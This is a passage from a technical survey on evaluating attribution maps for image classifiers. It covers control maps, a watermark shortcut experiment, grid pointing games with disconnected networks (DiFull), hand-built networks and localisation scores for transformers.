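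Some attribution methods behave partly like edge filters. In Yang and Kim's experiments, guided backpropagation highlighted a dog's edges whether or not the classifier used the dog, probably because the backward pass ends in the network's first layers, whose filters respond to edges in any image. Methods that multiply a gradient by the pixel value favour pixels with large values, which are the bright ones in the usual encoding.

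The network's architecture can add a fixed pattern to the map. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) describes this in video classifiers from the VideoMamba family. These networks process the patches of a clip one after another, and the pass that collects evidence from the whole clip runs backwards and ends with the first frame, so signals from that frame have the least time to fade. With one of the classifiers, Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, gave its highest importance to the first of 16 frames in 86.7% of clips, compared with about 6% expected by chance. On clips of pure noise, which contain nothing that could favour the early frames, the importance that MambaLRP (a version of LRP for these networks) gave to a frame had a correlation of −0.72 with the frame's position.

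### What a map can score without the model

An evaluator can measure these effects by running the same test on control maps, which are made without using the model. Common choices are random noise, a blob in the centre and the output of an edge filter.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, used all three to test maps for a detector of AI-generated product photos. For the localisation scores, they took 200 photos in which an AI tool had edited a marked region, and used that region as the target. They also ran a deletion test, blurring parts of the image instead of removing them, and averaged the drop in the detector's score. The table's last column shows how much larger that drop is than with a random map, with a 95% interval.

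| Map | Pointing game | Mass accuracy | Advantage over random map in deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge filter | 0.650 | 0.252 | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) |
| Centre blob | 0.560 | 0.216 | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.287 | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.170 | 0.207 | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) |

The edge filter, which does not use the detector, scored higher in the pointing game than every method that produced a usable map for all 200 photos. RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the detector's output, scored 0.800, but only five of its maps contained any positive importance. In the deletion test, occlusion and Integrated Gradients were clearly better than random noise, but neither control was reliably better.

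The result doesn't prove that the occlusion maps misrepresented the detector. The detector flagged only 75 of the 200 photos, so in many of the others it may not have used the edited region as evidence of AI generation. The editing tools also changed pixels outside the intended regions.

A centre blob is a stronger control when the object is large. Kuturin and colleagues compared the centre blob with their own best-localising map by average precision, which treats every pixel as a separate yes-or-no decision. On small edits, the centre blob scored 0.290 and their map 0.336. On the eight largest edits, the blob scored 0.925 and their map 0.743, since a very large edit almost always covers the middle of the picture. Zhang and colleagues defined a difficult subset for the pointing game, with smaller objects and more than one category per image, which should make a central guess less likely to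 succeed. Scoring a centre blob on the same subset shows how much of its advantage remains.

Trędowicz and colleagues included a centre control in a pointing game on 300 video clips with boxes around the hands and objects. The control scored 0.70, the same as Integrated Gradients and more than Layer-CAM (0.66). Their own method, READ, scored 0.81 and MambaLRP 0.90. They suggest the control did well because annotated objects tend to appear near the centre.

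If a map ties with a control, its localisation score is no evidence for the map, but the map may still be informative. On the same video dataset, Trędowicz and colleagues measured faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score. When they ranked the patches within each frame, Integrated Gradients scored 0.205 and the centre control scored 0.101. So Integrated Gradients carried information about the network that the pointing game did not detect.

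Which control scores highest depends on the dataset. In a task of finding the right moment in an instructional video, always choosing the middle of the clip succeeded in 7% of cases, while random choice succeeded in about half. Kuturin and colleagues therefore require a map to beat the highest-scoring control in each test, a rule they take from older benchmarks for predicting where people look.

Control maps can reveal flaws in a metric as well as in an attribution map. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues scored random noise, an edge filter and a centred blob on 14 metrics of faithfulness, robustness, complexity and sensitivity to the model. If a faithfulness metric ranks one of these control maps above maps from real attribution methods, the metric is at fault.

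### The watermark experiment

A control map shows what score is possible without the model, but not how much of a real attribution map comes from the model. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) investigated this by training networks with the same architecture on images in which the same visible feature had different roles.

Clark and colleagues made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photos and 4,800 dog photos, each 128 by 128 pixels. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos have a light, translucent watermark at the top, so the watermark is evidence for "dog". In the balanced version, half of the photos of each animal have it, so it doesn't help predict the class. The third version has no watermarks. They trained five networks on each version and repeated this for five random splits of the data.

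The table shows how well the networks separate the classes. AUROC, given here as a percentage, is the probability that a network gives a random dog photo a higher dog score than it gives a random cat photo.

| Training images | AUROC on confounded test images | AUROC on balanced test images | AUROC on test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
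| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded images lose 13 points when the watermark no longer indicates the class, so they had relied on it. Those trained on balanced images do about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps for every test image with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a related method based on Shapley values), deconvolution (the method behind DeconvNet) and two variants of LRP. Their measure, relative importance on the watermark (RIW), is the average importance of a watermark pixel divided by the average importance of all pixels. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12.1% of the image, so

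$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\text{mass accuracy on the watermark}}{0.121}$$

An RIW of 1 is the chance level. The next table gives the mean RIW on watermarked images, averaged over cats and dogs. The two controls depend only on the image, so they have the same value in every column.

| Map | Trained on confounded images | Trained on balanced images | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
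| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Pixel values of the image | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The values in the first column are only slightly higher than those in the second, and the third column has the highest values. If the maps mainly reflected reliance on the watermark, the first column would be much higher than the other two. On images without the watermark, the same pixels have an RIW close to 1 for every method and every kind of training.

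Across the three kinds of network, whether the test image contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW ($R^2$), depending on the method. Among the networks trained with watermarks, whether the watermark had been informative or balanced during training explained only 2% to 3%. When the networks trained without watermarks were included, training explained 8% to 31%, mostly because their maps gave the watermark more importance than the other networks' maps did.

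For the confounded networks, LRP-αβ puts 24.5% of its importance on a watermark that covers 12.1% of the image, which is 12.4 points above chance. The share is still 20.5% for the balanced networks and 20.4% for the Laplace filter, so only 4 of those points depend on whether the watermark was informative during training. An evaluator who had only the confounded networks could mistake the whole 12.4 points for detection of the shortcut.

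Clark and colleagues also trained networks on images with an inverted encoding, in which high numbers stand for dark pixels. The pictures and the accuracy stayed practically the same, but with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. This may be partly because Gradient SHAP compares each image with a reference image of zeros, which is black in the normal encoding and white in the inverted one. The two maps then measure different things and can both be correct, but a user who wants to know whether the network relies on the watermark would draw opposite conclusions from them.

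A second experiment, with photos of animals and vehicles, used brightness as the shortcut. AUROC fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when brightness no longer indicated the class, so the networks had relied on it heavily. Yet the importance that every method except deconvolution assigned to the brightness channel still depended mainly on how bright the test image was.

### How far the result reaches

The 2% to 3% figure understates the effect of training. Clark and colleagues calculated it from watermarked and clean images together, and the large difference between those two groups increases the total variation. Their published means and standard errors imply that, among watermarked images alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation. The methods therefore respond to the model's reliance on the watermark, and an average over many images can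 reveal it. On a single map, the effect would be hard to tell from ordinary variation between images.

The high values for networks trained without watermarks are also less of a problem than they seem. Adding watermarks to half of the test images lowers the AUROC of these networks from 89.8 to 87.1, so the watermark affects their output and a faithful map should give it some importance. Comparing networks from confounded and balanced training is cleaner, though even a balanced network may use the watermark as a suppressor, to cancel its effect on the part of the animal it covers.

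Taking absolute values may have hidden some of the difference between the networks, because it treats evidence for and against a class alike. The watermark should consistently count in favour of "dog" in a confounded network but have no consistent direction in a balanced one, so signed maps might have separated the two better.

Clark and colleagues tested five methods on small networks with three convolutional layers. They did not test plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or occlusion. They used each method's default settings because tuning for a known region is usually impossible in practice. They also did not control what the networks learned from the animals themselves.

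There seems to be no published reply to the study by Clark and colleagues yet, but the marker exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives a more favourable result for two methods the study left out, gradient and Grad-CAM. When the marker was present, both methods' maps of a network trained on marked images nearly always peaked on it. Their maps of a second network, trained without the marker, rarely peaked in the marker's corner. The exercise used a much smaller feature and only the highest pixel of each map, so it doesn't contradict the study. But it suggests that the study's conclusion, that salience is the main driver of importance, should not be extended to all attribution methods.

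### Why a planted shortcut needs a comparison model

Planted features are usually easy to see, so a map that highlights one may not be reflecting the model. *H-Sets* (2026) describes a test in which a classifier learns from images of handwritten digits containing a patch that is correlated with the label. The paper treats finding the patch as evidence that the attribution method captures the classifier's reliance on it. But an edge filter would also highlight a patch in an otherwise empty part of the image, so the map could have found it for another reason even if the classifier does rely on it.

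The evaluator therefore needs a second model that does not rely on the planted feature, with the same architecture and the same test images. If the map's score on the feature is 0.40 for the first model and 0.37 for the second, most of the first score is unrelated to the model's reliance on the feature. If the second score is 0.10, the map responds to what the model learned. Yang and Kim's model contrast score uses the same logic. SMERF includes a version of this comparison, because the same kind of box is relevant under some rules and irrelevant under others.

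The best comparison model is usually one trained on images where the feature is equally common in every class. A model that never saw the feature in training may react to it because it is new, as the networks trained without watermarks apparently did. Balanced training makes this less likely but doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature, so the evaluator should add the feature to test images and check that the class scores barely change. The evaluator also needs to train each model several times to separate the effect of the feature from chance differences between networks.

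The shortcut experiment in *Hide and Seek* extends this from two models to a series of models. It is designed to distinguish importance scores that reflect what a model relies on from scores that are artefacts of the attribution method.

A user who has one finished model and can't train another has to edit the images instead. DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between X-rays, and the resulting change in predictions was their strongest evidence that their networks used the markers. The attribution maps had led them to the markers, but a bright marker on a dark X-ray might have appeared in the maps even if the networks didn't use it.

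### Reporting a score with its controls

Two further controls apply to any map, with or without a planted feature. In the randomised-weight control, the evaluator replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the maps. In the wrong-class control, the evaluator keeps the trained network but computes the map for another class and scores it against the original object. A method that depends on what the network learned about the labelled class should score lower in both.

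Here is an example with invented numbers. An attribution method scores 0.74 in the pointing game on 200 images, with 148 hits. The objects cover 25% of the image on average, so 0.74 looks like an excellent result. For each control, let $b$ be the number of images where only the original map scores a hit, and $c$ the number where only the control does. With $n$ images, the advantage and its standard error are

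$$\Delta=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-\Delta^2\right)}$$

and the 95% interval is about $\Delta\pm1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$.

| Control | Score | $b$ | $c$ | Advantage of the original map | A clear advantage rules out that the score comes only from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre blob | 0.62 | 40 | 16 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) | the object's central position |
| Edge filter | 0.58 | 52 | 20 | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.24) | the object's strong edges |
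| Randomised weights | 0.60 | 50 | 22 | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.22) | the image and the architecture |
| Wrong class | 0.70 | 22 | 14 | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | structure that the map marks for any class |

The method scores higher than the control maps and its own maps of an untrained network, so training improves its localisation. But the map for a wrong class scores almost as high. The method may be highlighting anything the network detects as an object. If so, its score of 0.74 is not evidence that it shows why the network predicted this class.

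The formula assumes that the images are independent. Kuturin and colleagues had several edited versions of the same photos, so they treated each scene as one unit in their main analyses. This made some intervals up to 64% wider than when they counted each edited photo separately.

Researchers often report the correlation between the original and randomised maps instead of the randomised maps' score, but randomised maps can have a low correlation and still score well. In the earlier 10 by 10 example, suppose the trained network's map marks the upper half of the object box and the untrained network's map marks the lower half. Their correlation is −0.11, which suggests that the map depends strongly on training, yet both have a mass accuracy of 1. In the READ study, all four attribution methods had correlations of 0.06 or less after randomisation, so their maps depended on the trained weights.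 These correlations don't show what localisation score the untrained network would have received.

The result of the wrong-class control depends heavily on which class the evaluator picks. Trędowicz and colleagues compared maps for the predicted class with maps for the runner-up and found correlations of 0.71 for Layer-CAM and 0.70 for MambaLRP. With a random class instead of the runner-up, Layer-CAM stayed at 0.70 but MambaLRP fell to −0.09. Layer-CAM seems to mark much the same places for any class. MambaLRP's maps do depend on the class, and their similarity for the top two classes may be correct, because two actions that are hard for the network to distinguish are likely to share evidence. A random class is the fairer control for testing whether a map depends on the class at all.

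This control doesn't work with absolute values in a two-class model with a single output score. Evidence for "dog" is evidence against "cat" in such a model, so the maps for the two classes differ only in sign, and taking absolute values makes them identical. The evaluator has to keep the signs or use a comparison model instead.

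## Can the correct region be guaranteed by building the image or the network?

The tests with planted evidence require the evaluator to train a network. To score maps of an existing classifier, an evaluator can instead build the test image or rewire the network so that the evidence for a class comes from one known part of the input. A grid of photographs makes this likely, and cutting the network's connections between grid cells makes it certain. A network with hand-set weights fixes the role of every pixel. Each step also makes the test less representative of the classifiers people use.

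### Grids of photographs

The evaluator tiles four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid, using only photographs that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. The network processes the grid as one picture, and the evaluator computes a map for each of the four classes. The attribution for "zebra" should fall in the cell with the zebra photograph.

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced this test in 2021 as the grid pointing game. Despite the name, it doesn't look for the highest pixel. As Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), define it, the score for a cell $R$ is

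$$\text{Grid score}=\frac{\sum_{p\in R}\max(M_p,0)}{\sum_{p}\max(M_p,0)}$$

where $M_p$ is the importance of pixel $p$ and the lower sum runs over the whole grid. This is mass accuracy with the whole cell as the expected region and negative values set to zero. A uniform map on an $n$ by $n$ grid scores $1/n^2$, which is 0.25 for a 2 by 2 grid and 0.11 for a 3 by 3 grid.

A cell is easier to defend as the correct region than a box around the object, because the cell also includes the object's surroundings. If the network recognises ducks by the water, a map that marks the water scores well because the water is in the duck's cell. The evaluator also needs no boxes or outlines.

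The grid also removes the advantage that control maps have on ordinary photographs. A map that ignores the class is the same for all four classes, so its four scores add up to 1 and average exactly 0.25, whether it is a centre blob, an edge filter or noise.

### The Focus score and its extension

In 2022, Arias-Duart, Parés and colleagues proposed a closely related metric, the Focus score. Their mosaics also have four cells, but two show the target class and two show other classes. The score is the share of positive importance that falls on the two target cells, so the chance level is 0.5.

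Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, extended the score to maps with negative values. They sort a map's importance into four sums, like the counts of right and wrong answers in a classification test:

| | Target-class cells | Other cells |
|---|---|---|
| Positive importance | true positive ($tp$) | false positive ($fp$) |
| Negative importance | false negative ($fn$) | true negative ($tn$) |

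The Focus score is then the precision, $tp/(tp+fp)$. The same four sums also give other common measures, such as the specificity, $tn/(tn+fp)$, which can differ widely from the precision. A map with +9 on the target cells, +1 on the others and no negative values has a precision of 0.9 and a specificity of 0. B-cos networks are designed so that their own computation can be read as a map. Fresz and colleagues found that these maps had high precision but a specificity close to 0, because they contain hardly any negative values.

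Specificity relies on a stronger assumption than precision does. It assumes that a photograph of a car is evidence against "tabby cat", but the car may leave the score for "tabby cat" unchanged. A faithful map would then have no negative importance in the car photograph, and any small positive value there would reduce its specificity to 0.

### When two cells share evidence

Both scores assume that the evidence for a class lies only in the cells that show it. Rao and colleagues give a counterexample with two dogs of different breeds in opposite corners of a grid. The network classifies each photograph correctly on its own, but in the grid the occlusion map for the first breed marks both dogs. Occlusion importance is a measured drop in the class score, so the network seems to use the second dog as evidence for the first breed.

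Filtering by confidence doesn't prevent this. Suppose a photograph of breed B gives B a raw score of 20, breed A a score of 10 and every other class a score of 0. The network's confidence in B is above 99.99%, so the photograph passes the filter. If the photograph of A contributes 20 to the score for A, and the grid's other two photographs contribute nothing, A's cell supplies 20 of the 30 points, so the inside share $\rho$ is 2/3. A perfect map then scores 0.67, while a map that wrongly leaves out the dog of breed B scores 1.

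Fresz and colleagues tested the effect with two sets of mosaics, one of tabby cats and sports cars and one of two similar dog breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog. With a ResNet-50, precision was much lower on the dogs, and the ranking of the eight attribution methods varied much more between mosaics. Agreement between rankings was 0.88 for cats and cars but 0.25 for the dogs, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking on every mosaic and 0 means chance.

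The ResNet-50 placed each breed among its top five classes on 99.5% of the dog mosaics, compared with about 75% for the cats and cars. Fresz and colleagues suggest that all four photographs of dogs support both breeds. If so, the maps may be right, and precision may be low because the expected region is wrong. Even if an evaluator chooses classes that look very different to a person, those classes may still share features that the network uses.

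### Cutting the connections between cells

Rao and colleagues therefore changed the network so that the other cells cannot affect the score. A convolutional classifier has a backbone, the convolutional layers that turn the picture into feature maps, and a classification head, which turns the feature maps into class scores. On an ordinary grid, the network applies the head at every position and averages the results, so every cell can affect every class score. Their test DiFull (for "fully disconnect") removes these links:

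1. The evaluator passes each of the four photographs through the backbone separately, so no filter ever covers parts of two photographs.
2. Each cell gets its own classification head, a copy of the trained one.
3. Each head receives the feature maps of its own cell only. The weights from all other cells are zero.
4. The evaluator chooses one head, for example the top-left one, and computes a map of its class score over the whole grid.

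Nothing in the other three cells can change this score, so the inside share of the top-left cell is exactly 1. A map that scores 0.6 therefore has at least 40% of its importance in the wrong place, whatever the network learned. Painting the other cells grey would not guarantee this, because the network could still use a grey square's shape and position.

The guarantee covers only the regions that cannot be important. Inside the top-left cell, the network may use the dog's head, the grass or a watermark, and DiFull doesn't distinguish between them. A map scores 1 even if it marks only a patch of irrelevant sky or a single pixel in the correct cell. Fresz and colleagues point out that their own measures have the same single-pixel loophole. Rao and colleagues call a high DiFull score necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

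The second test, DiPart, keeps the separate heads but passes the whole grid through the backbone at once. A filter near the edge of a cell can then pick up part of the neighbouring photograph. This is closer to an ordinary network, but the guarantee weakens near the borders, especially in networks whose late-layer filters respond to large areas of the picture.

### The set-up and the repeated class

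The first experiments used two small networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended them to seven networks, with VGG19 and ResNet152 as the main examples. They used 2 by 2 grids of ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99, and computed 2,000 maps per method for each test.

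The ordinary grid test used 500 grids of four distinct classes and scored all four cells. DiFull and DiPart used 1,000 grids in which the top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, and scored only those two corners. Both copies would be evidence for the class in an ordinary grid, but the separate heads in DiFull let only one copy affect the score. A method that marks both is therefore responding to features of the class whether or not the score depends on them.

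The usual comparison of methods has another flaw. Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while gradient methods trace the score back to the pixels, which is much harder. Rao and colleagues corrected this by running every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. The table summarises the main results.

| Method | Layer | Ordinary grid | DiFull |
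|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients | Input | Close to chance | Near perfect |
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients | Last convolutional | About as good as Grad-CAM | Near perfect |
| LRP, with suitable settings | Input | High | Near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional | High | Marks both copies of the class |
| Occlusion | Input | Good on about half of the grids | Near perfect |
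| RISE | Input | Good on about half of the grids | Good on about half of the grids |

### What the results say about each family of methods

Gradient methods pass DiFull almost automatically. The gradient of the score with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, so the map is zero there. Occlusion passes too, because covering a disconnected photograph does not change the score. RISE fails because it covers many places at once with random masks, and a pixel in a disconnected cell gets credit when it shares a mask with a pixel that affects the score.

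The poor scores of gradient methods on ordinary grids are harder to interpret because the score ignores negative values. Suppose the positive values in the correct cell sum to 10 and the negative values to −4, while in each of the other three cells they sum to 8 and −8. The grid score is 10/34, or 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected by chance, even though the net contribution is +6 in the correct cell and 0 in the others.

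Blurring the map lets such values cancel before scoring. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM after a wide enough blur. With a slightly narrower blur, the rank correlation between the two methods' scores rose from 0.30 to 0.78, meaning that they ranked the grids more similarly. But blurring did little for Gradient × Input on networks with batch normalisation, a common type of layer that recentres a network's internal signals. Blurring also spreads some importance across cell borders, which slightly lowers the DiFull score.

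Grad-CAM fails because it uses a single weight per filter, averaged over the whole grid. If a filter responds equally to the dog in the top-left cell and the dog in the bottom-right cell, both dogs get the same importance, even though only the first has a gradient. With one such filter, the score is 0.5. Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM have the same problem because they also use one weight per filter. Layer-CAM avoids this by multiplying the response at each position by the gradient at that position.

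How much this matters depends on the network. A ResNet averages its last feature maps over all positions before computing the class score, so every position has the same weight, and Grad-CAM's single weight per filter loses nothing at that layer. A network that treats positions differently is more like DiFull. Rao and colleagues mention models that learn to rely on a fixed part of the image. Grad-CAM could mark an object outside that part, where the model ignores it.

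LRP had the best results overall, but they depended heavily on the setting $\gamma$, which controls how much extra weight the backward pass gives to positive contributions. With $\gamma$ at 0.01 or below, the maps localised poorly, especially at the input. Higher values worked well, probably because the signs from the last layer then reach the pixels almost unchanged. However, these maps leave out much of the negative evidence inside the network.

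Rao and colleagues also showed that LRP can fail DiFull. They added a layer in which one neuron sums the signals from the disconnected cells and another computes the negative of that sum. The two cancel in the next layer, so the network's output stays the same for every image. But the version of LRP with the best scores follows only positive contributions, so it assigns nearly all the importance to the disconnected cells through the positive neuron. LRP's near-perfect DiFull score therefore depends on the network's internal structure, and LRP can fail on another network with identical outputs.

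### Networks with weights set by hand

To know the right answer inside a cell, an evaluator has to know what the network does with each pixel. Training the network on designed images doesn't guarantee that knowledge. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. Even a network that uses the intended object, such as a square, might recognise it from its corners alone.

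Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore chose the weights themselves. In their main task, each image contains patches of several colours on a plain background, and the network has to name the colour that covers the most pixels. It first tests each pixel for each target colour. For a target colour $(R,G,B)$ and a pixel $(r,g,b)$, the test is

$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big)$$

where $I_R(r)$ is 1 if $r=R$ and 0 otherwise, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If all three values match, $C$ is 3 − 2 = 1. If only two match, it is 0. Later layers add up the results, so the raw score for a colour is the number of its pixels. Every pixel of that colour matters equally, and once the network converts the scores to probabilities, pixels of the other target colours count against it.

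Since every relevant pixel is known, the evaluator can check coverage as well as position. Zhang, Li and colleagues combine precision (here equal to mass accuracy computed from absolute values) and recall (the share of the relevant area that the map marks) into an $F_1$ score, and a method fails if its score is below 0.5. A map can therefore no longer score well by marking just one of many relevant pixels. If 100 pixels matter and the map marks only one of them, precision is 1 but recall is 0.01, so $F_1$ is about 0.02.

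Several methods passed or failed depending on their settings. Integrated Gradients failed with a black reference image but passed when the reference was the true background, a very dark grey with the value 20 in each colour channel. LIME, which divides the image into segments and estimates the effect of each, failed with one segmentation program and passed with two others. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Grad-CAM passed when the test counted only evidence for the class and blurred the correct region to allow for Grad-CAM's low resolution.

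The result for Integrated Gradients shows that even in a hand-built network, which pixels are important can depend on how importance is defined. The designers added extra channels that make the network react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, including black, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar images. With these channels active, replacing a background pixel with black can change the output, so a map that compares the image with a black one may be right to mark the background, even though the designers' mask defines importance differently.

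Zhang, Li and colleagues also used the extra channels to check the insertion and deletion tests, which other studies use as evidence of faithfulness. They ranked the attribution methods by each test and compared each ranking with the one based on the known pixels. Without the extra channels, the rank correlation was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. With them, it fell to 0.02 and 0.47. The designers choose how strong the effect is, so these numbers don't apply to trained networks. But they show that an insertion or deletion score can't replace a known region unless the test itself has been checked.

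### Are these tests too artificial?

Tiled photographs are unlike the images classifiers normally receive. The ResNet-50's top prediction was "tabby" or "sports car" for only 44.5% of the mosaics of cats and cars. Some other predictions may have been of similar classes, such as another kind of cat, and Fresz and colleagues had not selected the photographs by classification confidence. Still, a map of the "tabby" score for such a mosaic often explains a class that the network did not predict.

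DiFull avoids part of this problem because each photograph goes through the backbone alone and at its usual size, so the feature maps are the same as in normal use. The separate heads are still unnatural. Rao and colleagues accept that typical networks aren't built this way, so they added DiPart. Most methods scored about the same on both tests.

The hand-built network is further from normal use. It has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, comparable in size to a small ResNet, but it counts exact colours, which a trained classifier is unlikely to do. Zhang, Li and colleagues present it as a sanity check and list its difference from trained networks as a limitation.

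How much the artificiality matters depends on the claim being tested. A single failure, even on an artificial network, refutes the claim that a method works for convolutional networks in general. If the claim is only that the method works on a particular ResNet, a failure on a rewired network may be irrelevant, as Grad-CAM's failure partly is. A pass is weak evidence for either claim, since gradient methods are mathematically guaranteed to pass DiFull and can still produce noisy maps on the original network.

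### Grid scores for transformers

Attention in a vision transformer passes information between all patches, so after one layer every patch can contain information from all four cells. DiPart would therefore not disconnect any cell. A version of DiFull would have to process each cell separately or block attention between cells. Rao and colleagues left transformers to future work, and there seems to be no published test of this kind yet.

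*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reports ordinary grid scores on 500 grids for four transformers, alongside mass accuracy on object boxes in single photographs. The main text describes the grid score as a test of the highest location, but the formula in the appendix is the share of positive importance in the cell. The table gives some of the results, in percent, for a standard transformer (ViT-B) and for DINO-B, which learned its features from images without labels. DAVE is the paper's own method, LeGrad adds up gradients of the attention weights, and AttnLRP and Chefer-LRP adapt LRP to transformers.

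| Method | Grid score, ViT-B | Grid score, DINO-B | Mass in box, ViT-B | Mass in box, DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9 | 37.0 | 58.5 | 72.2 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 29.0 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 37.5 | 60.8 | 76.0 |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0 | 50.0 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 51.3 | 78.6 | 83.4 |

On DINO-B, LeGrad ranks second of the seven tested methods by mass in the box but last by grid score, where it is only 4 points above the chance level of 25%. One explanation is that it marks objects of any class, which is enough to score well on a photograph with one main object but not on a grid with four.

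The low grid scores don't show how much of the error lies in the maps. DAVE's highest score on an ordinary transformer was 65.8%, on DeiT-III-B, another of the four. If the network used only the right cell, the map put at least 34% of the importance in the wrong place. But attention could have brought in evidence from the other cells, and then even a perfect map would score below 100%. The resolution adds to the uncertainty, because the models take 224 by 224 pixel images. If the grids were this size too, each photograph was only half as wide as the images the models normally see.

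The type of network greatly affects the grid score. On two B-cos transformers, DAVE scored 84.0% and 88.4%, and the networks' own maps scored 79.7% and 87.7%. These networks may keep the evidence for each class more strictly within its cell, or their computation may be easier to map. The grid score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Other recent comparisons don't use grids. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) scores maps of convolutional networks and transformers against object boxes and outlines. Most methods score at least 0.92 in the pointing game on a ResNet-50, while plain gradients and Integrated Gradients fall to between 0.58 and 0.67 on several kinds of transformer. The maps could be worse, or the transformers could be using more of the background, which a grid would count as part of the correct region.

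For transformers, an evaluator can at least measure the inside share of a cell by swapping photographs. This requires no object outlines and leaves no holes in the image. If the score for "zebra" hardly changes when other photographs replace the three neighbours, but disappears when another photograph replaces the zebra, then $\rho$ is close to 1 for that grid. A low grid score would then be evidence against the map.

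## Can a localisation score judge the model instead of the map?

Some researchers use localisation scores to judge the model instead of the map. They trust the attribution map and take a low score as a sign that the model relies on something other than the object. The formulas stay the same, but the evaluator now uses the score to learn the inside share $\rho$.

### One number and two unknowns

Let $b=A(R)-T(R)$ be the map's error in the expected region. It is positive if the map puts too much importance there and negative if it puts too little. Mass accuracy is then

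$$s=\rho+b$$

Evaluators who test maps assume a value for $\rho$, usually 1, and attribute any shortfall in the score to $b$, whereas those who test models assume that $b$ is close to 0 and read $\rho$ from the score. A single score can't test both the map and the model, because each test assumes a value for the quantity that the other measures.

Judging the model by a localisation score therefore requires separate evidence that the map is faithful. The size of the error $b$ is at most $d$, the distance between the map and the evidence the model used. If the evaluator knows that $d$ is at most 0.1, a score of 0.3 puts $\rho$ between 0.2 and 0.4. If $d$ could be as large as 0.5, $\rho$ could be anything from 0 to 0.8.

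Comparing two models with the same attribution method only helps if the method errs by about the same amount on both. With errors of up to 0.2, a model that scores 0.60 could have $\rho$ = 0.4 while one that scores 0.30 has $\rho$ = 0.5.

Object boxes can't show whether an attribution map reflects what the model uses. Suppose an evaluator tries five attribution methods, keeps the one with the highest mass accuracy, and cites its score of 0.9 as proof that the model uses the object. The selection favoured maps that fall on objects, so the chosen method might also have scored 0.9 on a model that uses the background.

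### The outside-to-inside ratio

An early example of the reversed use comes from Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*. (Sebastian Bach later published under the name Lapuschkin.) They wanted to know how much two classifiers of the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs relied on context. One was a convolutional network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises many small patches of an image in one long list of numbers and passes the list to a linear classifier. For each LRP map, they divided the mean relevance outside the object box by the mean relevance inside it:

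$$\mu=\frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q\in P_{\text{out}}}R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{in}}}R_p}$$

Here $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$, and $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the pixels inside and outside the box. A high ratio is supposed to mean that the classifier uses a lot of context.

If relevance is non-negative and the box covers a fraction $a$ of the image, the ratio follows from mass accuracy:

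$$\mu=\frac{a\,(1-s)}{(1-a)\,s}$$

The ratio of mean relevance outside the box to mean relevance inside it is 1 for a uniform map, whatever the size of the box, so unlike mass accuracy, it corrects for object size. A mass accuracy of 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.25 if the box covers 20% of the image, and 1.5 if it covers 60%. But the correction can hide heavy use of the background. If the box covers 10% of the image, a ratio of 0.25 looks like a strong focus on the object, even though 69% of the relevance lies outside the box.

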